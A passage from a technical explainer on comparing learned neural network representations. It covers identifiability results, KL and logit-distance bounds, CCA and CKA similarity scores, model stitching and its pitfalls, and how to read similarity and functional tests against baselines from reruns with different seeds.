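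### When the outputs determine the last layer

Under some conditions, two networks with the same outputs must have closely related representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for networks that calculate the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all labels y′

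Here f(x) is the representation in the last layer before the output, and g(y) is a list of weights for label y, with one weight per unit. Most classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose a second network, with representation f′ and weights g′, gives the same probabilities for every input:

1. For any two labels a and b, the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x) is the same in both networks.
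2. Taking the logarithm of this ratio cancels the sum in the formula and leaves (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). This must equal (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
3. If the layer has m units, choose m pairs of labels and write their weight differences as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x). The same linear transformation therefore turns one network's representation into the other's for every input.

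The proof requires m linearly independent weight differences, and therefore at least m + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand units. A BERT model with 768 units that classifies reviews as positive or negative has only two labels, so many different last layers could give the same predictions.

The theorem guarantees a CCA score of 1 but not a high CKA score, because the transformation may stretch the layer. The theorem applies only to the last layer, and it is more useful for comparing reruns than for comparing objectives. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained on grammar have different labels, so they can't give the same probabilities.

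### When the outputs are only close

Reruns never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations. They compared two networks' probabilities, p and p′, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over labels drawn from p. It is closely related to the usual training loss for classifiers and language models.

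They proved that the KL divergence can be as small as one likes while the representations remain far from any linear match. In their construction, the points for each label form a cluster near that label's weights. The second network has the same clusters in a different order, and the label weights move with them, so each input still gets the highest probability for the same label. Making the weights longer pushes the probability of every other label towards zero. The outputs then become almost identical, but the clusters stay where they are:

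| Length of the label weights | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

For example, two networks may both give "cat" a probability near 1 for the same photograph, while one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "truck" second. This difference hardly affects the KL divergence because both alternatives have tiny probabilities, but it can correspond to a completely different arrangement of the clusters.

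Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar after ordinary training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last layer. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. Their outputs were not close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but the stronger claim that this can happen even when outputs are nearly identical depends on the construction. Two units also force the ten clusters into a plane, and a wider layer might allow fewer such reorderings.

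They also defined a stricter distance between outputs, based on how much differences in log probability vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2mε, where m is the number of units in the layer. Since 1 is already a large dissimilarity, the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2m), or about 0.00065 for 768 units. The CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the bound to apply.

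### A bound based on logits

A later result uses logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) that a network calculates before converting them to probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first shift the logits so that they add up to zero for each input. They then define d² as the squared difference between two networks' logits, added over labels and averaged over inputs, and prove that

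mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m × μ)

where m is the number of units in the last layer and μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the m directions they use. Both networks must have the same labels and the same number of units, with more labels than units, and μ must be above zero.

With 50 units, μ = 0.2 and d² = 1, the mean CCA must be at least 0.9. If μ is 0.01 instead, the lower bound is −1, which is uninformative. The bound is therefore useful only when the difference between the logits is small relative to their variation in the weakest direction.

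A small KL divergence can guarantee a small logit distance too, but only if no label's probability ever falls below some minimum τ:

d² ≤ 4(log τ)² / τ × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound even weaker.

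The researchers tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others matched its logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, both kinds classified 48% to 49% of images correctly, but their mean CCA with the teacher was about 0.77 for the logit-matching students and 0.52 for the others. On artificial pictures of birds, linear probes could recover attributes such as crest colour from the logit-matching students, but did barely better than chance on the others. The logit-matching students also had lower KL divergence from the teacher on the bird pictures, so the probe result doesn't show what happens when both kinds match the teacher's probabilities equally well.

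The two objectives used to train these students have the same purpose. The choice between them hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it had a large effect on the last layer.

Both bounds concern the last layer only, and extending them to earlier layers would require new theory.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines what it means for repeated training to give the same representation within a set error tolerance. In its experiments, pretrained models nearly met this standard. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, could resolve the remaining linear differences.

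### What this means for a gap between objectives

Networks trained on different objectives can have clearly different representations without differing in their outputs. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on the task in which the first input is 4 or −4, five with a weak penalty on large weights and five with a weak penalty on large activations and upper weights. If training finds the best solution each time, reruns with the same objective differ only by a rotation, so the seed baseline is 1. The between-objective similarity is 0.86, and the permutation test gives its smallest possible p-value, 1/126. Yet all ten networks compute practically the same function, and training more seeds would only make the gap in similarity more certain.

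Differences between seeds can be just as unimportant, as with the starting angles in the rotated-character networks. So networks trained on two different objectives may have a similarity score no lower than that of reruns with different seeds, and still differ in ways that matter more than anything the seed changes.

Networks can also differ in function when there is no gap in similarity. They may use the same representation differently, as the two copies of network A do, or rely on different features that happen to arrange the test inputs in the same way. The difference may also lie in features that account for little of the variance and so barely affect CKA.

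### What the measures do describe

This does not make the measures faulty. They describe the geometry of a representation, meaning how its points lie relative to each other. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) shows that RSA and two other common methods for analysing brain activity all depend on the same summary of the activity patterns. This summary determines the geometry, and with it how well any feature can be decoded.

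Harvey and colleagues' interpretation of CKA as average agreement between linear readouts supports the same defence. The average gives no special weight to the task the network performs, so a gap in CKA suggests that new readouts trained on the two layers would tend to differ, even if the networks' own outputs don't.

Some researchers hold that a representation consists only of the similarities between its points, so two networks with the same geometry have the same representation by definition, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even on this view, the score depends on the test inputs and leaves out what many researchers want to know, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or their surface. They say their results are not an indictment of representational similarity analysis itself.

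Geometry can also reveal properties that don't show in the outputs. In the networks Braun and colleagues studied, solutions with identical outputs differed in how well they withstood noise in the weights. A gap between the representations learned under two objectives may reflect such a difference, which comparing outputs under normal conditions would miss.

Davari and colleagues likewise don't advise against CKA, but they urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from different sources. A grid of networks trained with one recipe avoids much of that problem.

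## Testing directly whether two networks work the same way

A researcher can test whether two networks work the same way by comparing their answers, their mistakes and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and by checking whether parts of one network work inside the other. Each test needs its own baseline from networks that differ only in their seeds, because these also disagree on some inputs. The grid of networks trained for the similarity scores can supply these baselines.

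### Agreement of predictions and errors

The simplest measure is disagreement, the share of inputs for which two networks give different answers. Klabunde and colleagues point out that accuracy limits how large it can be. If one network gets 10% of the test images wrong and another gets 12% wrong, they must disagree on at least 2% of the images and can disagree on at most 22%. A corrected version shows where the observed value falls in this range:

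normalised disagreement = (observed − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the two networks disagree on 8% of the images, the result is (8 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 0.3. The correction matters when one objective leads to lower accuracy than the other, because less accurate networks can disagree on more images.

Two networks can also be equally accurate but fail on different inputs. Bo and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the errors were independent. By chance, two networks that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

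The permutation test for similarity scores also works for disagreement. The researcher can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen category and a 0 for the others. The squared distance between two such lists is 2 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so disagreement is half the average squared distance. The researcher can therefore use disagreement in place of the squared distances when calculating pseudo-F.

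Networks trained on different objectives often have outputs that can't be compared, such as a next word and a grammaticality judgement. One solution is to train the same kind of linear classifier on each network's activations and compare the classifiers' answers. This shows what a classifier can do with the activations, which may differ from what the network itself does with them.

### Behaviour on shifted inputs

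To tell apart networks that rely on different cues, a researcher needs inputs on which a cue is missing or misleading, as in the pixel experiment by Dujmović and colleagues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also added pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs, but here the colour of the pixels indicated the category. A network trained on these images did barely better than chance on the original photographs, while a network trained on the originals did about equally well with and without the pixels.

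Reruns with different seeds can differ much more on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones, as the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT did on misleading sentences. With only one network per objective, even a large difference on shifted inputs could be due to the seed. The baseline therefore has to compare reruns on the same shifted inputs used to compare objectives.

Bo and colleagues used some shifted image datasets that kept the ImageNet categories but changed how the pictures looked, and others that introduced new categories. The first kind is better for testing the networks' own classifications, because the second requires a new readout.

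### How stitching works

Agreement between outputs doesn't show whether two networks reach them through similar intermediate steps. Stitching tests this by connecting the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the idea in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a method for comparing training objectives:

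1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the lower layers of B, up to some depth, and the upper layers of A, from that depth on.
3. Put a small joining layer between them. In an image network, it replaces the activations at each position with weighted sums of them, using the same weights at every position. In a transformer, it does the same for each token.
4. Train only the joining layer, on the task that A performs.
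5. Measure the error of the stitched network on new inputs.

The result is the stitching penalty:

stitching penalty = test error of the stitched network − test error of network A

If network A misclassifies 6% of the test images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that A's upper layers classify the images at least as accurately with B's lower layers as with A's own.

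A joining layer is necessary because even a copy of A with its units reordered would fail if connected directly. But a joining layer that is too powerful could learn the task itself, and the stitched network would then succeed regardless of what B's lower layers had learned. Bansal and colleagues showed that retraining all the layers above the connection can fail to distinguish a trained lower part from an untrained one. A simple joining layer can realign the activations while adding little computation.

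As a further check, the lower layers of an untrained network were connected to the upper layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the joining layer alone could not make up for the lack of training. But the penalty was low at the earliest layers, so a successful stitch there is little evidence of what training achieved.

The result of stitching also depends on its direction. Almudévar and Ortega prove that one successful stitch shows only that B's layer contains the information about the task that A's layer has, and the reverse need not hold. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself converts one into the other, but the output may have lost information that was in the input. They recommend stitching in both directions, dividing each stitched network's accuracy by that of the unstitched network, and reporting the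 lower ratio.

To compare prediction and grammar networks, a researcher would train a layer to connect the lower layers of a prediction network to the upper layers of a grammar network, then measure how much performance on grammaticality drops. The baseline is the drop when the lower layers come from another grammar network. The reverse direction, from lower grammar layers to upper prediction layers, needs its own baseline from pairs of prediction networks. As Klabunde and colleagues note, training the connecting layer also introduces randomness, so it is worth repeating that training with several seeds.

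### Networks that stitch well despite low CKA

Bansal and colleagues first trained two networks from different starting weights for each of six architectures, including ResNets of different widths and depths and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, they could stitch each pair at every layer with almost no loss of accuracy, at most about 3 points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

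They then compared a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, with one trained on labels. They added a linear classifier to the SimCLR network after training it, so labels affected only its last layer. CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, lower than between reruns of the supervised network. The stitching penalty was still at most 3 points in either direction, within the range for reruns.

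The objective made more difference than the seed when measured by CKA, but not when measured by stitching. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the representations differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. A joining layer can ignore these directions by giving them no weight. Such directions could also explain part of the divergence that Grigg and colleagues found with CKA in the last blocks of similar networks.

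The baseline for each architecture comes from a single pair of reruns, so it doesn't show how much the penalty varies from pair to pair. The penalty also reflects only how many images the stitched network gets right, and two networks with equal accuracy may get different images wrong.

On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched a supervised ResNet-50 to published networks trained with three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. The stitched networks also worked at every layer, with a penalty of up to 5 points. The published networks had different training recipes, which would probably raise the penalty, so the recipes don't explain why stitching worked. But without ImageNet reruns, we can't tell whether a change of seed alone would produce a penalty as large as 5 points.

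Changing the labels had more effect at later layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks only to distinguish animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or all of the labels replaced at random. They then connected the lower layers of each network to the upper layers of a normally trained one. The first half of the layers worked as well as the normal network's own, except when all the labels were random.

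### Success for the wrong reasons

If stitching measures similarity, a layer should connect best to the layer at about the same depth in another network. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, connecting every block of each network to every block of the others. But late layers also worked well as substitutes for much earlier ones, with accuracy near 90%.

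They offer two explanations. The late layers may still contain everything the receiving network needs, which for this task is only the image's category. Or the joining layer may have learned to produce activations that are unlike the ones the upper layers normally receive but still lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the joined activations were from the normal ones. The differences were mostly in the predicted direction, but too small and inconsistent to be conclusive.

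Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence that stitching produces unusual activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually tell stitched activations from normal ones, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to their counterparts.

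Another test measured how often each layer's best match was the right one, both within one network and between reruns. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNet, which has 8 layers, and 8.3% of the time for the vision transformer, which has 12.

| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, reruns | Transformer, same network | Transformer, reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining layer trained on the task | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
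| Joining layer fitted to activations | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |

When the joining layer was trained on the task, some layers worked better in place of a given layer than that layer itself did. The joining layer started from the best match to the normal activations, so training must have moved it away from that match.

A stitched network can also succeed when its two parts rely on different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to recognise the colour while the digit varied at random. They then trained the joining layer on images where each digit had its own colour. At every layer, connecting the colour network's lower part to the digit network's upper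 part gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone.

The colour network might have passed on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and used only such patches for the stitching. They took the upper layers from a network trained to recognise digits in greyscale images. The stitched network identified every colour correctly, although its input contained no digits.

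Smith and colleagues replaced the lower network with artificial activations, made by adding noise to one random point per category. When they connected these to an ImageNet network before its third block, accuracy was 97%, compared with 76% for the intact network on photographs. They suggest that stitching works whenever the activations form well-separated clusters, since the joining layer can move each cluster to a region that the upper layers assign to some category. Accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap.

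These last two experiments depart from the usual procedure, because the joining layer learned a task that the upper network had never performed. They weaken the evidence from later layers, where any network that classifies well will have clustered the categories, but they don't show that the SimCLR and supervised networks use different information. The artificial clusters gave less than 5% accuracy before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, so success there can't come from clustering alone. However, an untrained network can succeed in the earliest layers. Stitching is therefore most informative at depths where both controls fail, and running them shows whether a network has any such layers.

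A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a joining layer that works. This explanation is less likely if reruns stitch well at the same layer under the same procedure. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-trained stitching a suitable way to show that two networks are not functionally similar.

### Training on the task or matching activations

Instead of training the joining layer on the task, researchers can use direct matching, which chooses the layer that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's. If X_B and X_A are the matrices of activations and M contains the joining layer's weights, direct matching minimises ‖X_B M − X_A‖. Ordinary least squares finds M without any training. The researcher uses the upper layers only after the fitting, to measure accuracy, so the joining layer can't exploit their weaknesses.

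*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared task training with direct matching on reruns of three image networks. Task training usually came close to the original accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others. This is because it fits all of A's activations, including differences that don't affect the upper layers' output, and the small error that remains may lie in a direction that affects that output strongly.

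CKA between the joined activations and network A's normal activations went down as task training improved the stitched network's performance. In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the joining layer to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with practically no change in accuracy.

Direct matching does better as a similarity measure. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* on image networks. The rank correlation between stitched accuracy and differences in probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The correlation was as low as 0.63 for CKA in the sensitivity test and 0.42 for PWCCA in the specificity test.

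A researcher can use both methods, since they err in opposite directions:

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both methods succeed | B's activations can replace A's in a form that A's upper layers normally receive |
| Only task training succeeds | B's layer has enough information for the task, but the stitched network may use it in an abnormal way |
| Both fail, though reruns succeed | The layers are not interchangeable through a simple joining layer |

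Even direct matching can miss that two networks rely on different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues connected the lower layers of four networks to the upper layers of one supervised CIFAR-10 network. The four were that same network, a rerun of it, a SimCLR network, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. They measured how well each stitched network's predictions agreed with those of the intact network that supplied the upper layers. In the deep layers, agreement was high for all four, whether they fitted the joining layer to the labels, to the intact network's predictions or to its activations.

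Their stricter version tests whether the two networks also ignore the same differences between images:

1. For each training photograph, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the lower network represents the result almost exactly as it represents the photograph.
2. Run the upper network, intact, on these artificial images and record its activations or predictions.
3. Fit the joining layer so that the stitched network reproduces them.
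4. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

If the intact upper network also treats each artificial image like the matching photograph, the joining layer learns the same correspondence as before. Otherwise, it learns a wrong one, and the stitched network does poorly on photographs.

With this method, agreement was highest when the supervised network was compared with itself, lower for the rerun, lower still for the SimCLR network, and at chance for the network that relied on pixels. The SimCLR network was therefore less similar to the supervised network than the rerun was, whereas ordinary stitching had suggested the opposite. The same pattern held for other architectures and a larger set of photographs.

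The new method leaves the question open. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check it against, so they judged it by whether it ranked the four networks as they expected. The artificial images also look unlike anything the networks trained on, and networks may respond differently to them even if they respond similarly to real photographs.

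### Removing matched directions

Another test is to remove something that two networks appear to share and check whether both lose the same ability:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and use CCA to find a direction in each layer such that the activations along the two directions are strongly correlated.
2. In each network, replace the activation along that direction with its average over all inputs.
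3. Pass the altered activations through the network's own upper layers and record which answers change.
4. Repeat this with random directions of similar variance, and with pairs of reruns.

The two copies of network A described earlier have identical hidden layers but different upper weights. Removing the animal–vehicle direction destroys the first copy's ability to tell animals from vehicles but has no effect on the second, which uses only size.

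Variance is a poor guide to which directions to remove. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the joining layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions, those chosen by training on the task gave higher accuracy than those chosen to preserve the most variance. A better approach is to test many directions and rank them by how much their removal changes the output. Removal can also produce activations that the upper layers never normally receive, and removing random directions for comparison helps show how much of the damage these activations cause.

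### Reading the two comparisons together

The researcher now has two results, one for the similarity score and one for function, each compared with its own baseline from reruns. A small grid can easily miss a difference, so failing to find one is not enough to place a result within the baseline. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 1 point of stitching penalty beyond the rerun level, and check that the uncertainty interval excludes anything larger.

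Different functional tests can also put the same pair of objectives in different columns of the table below. For SimCLR and supervised training on CIFAR-10, the result is within the rerun baseline under ordinary stitching but beyond it under the stricter version. Any conclusion should therefore state which test it is based on.

| | Function within its rerun baseline | Function beyond its rerun baseline |
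|---|---|---|
| Similarity score within the seed baseline | The objective made no detectable difference beyond that of the seed. The networks may work the same way, but the evidence covers only the layers, inputs and abilities tested. | The objective changed what the networks do. They may use similar activations differently, rely on cues that happen to arrange the test inputs alike, or differ in low-variance features or in another layer. |
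| Similarity score beyond the seed baseline | The objective changed the arrangement of the activations without a detectable effect on the behaviour tested. The change may lie in directions the networks don't use, or may matter only for other inputs or tasks. | The objective, or something that changed along with it, affected both the representation and the behaviour. To show that one caused the other, the researcher must alter the activations and see the behaviour change as predicted. |
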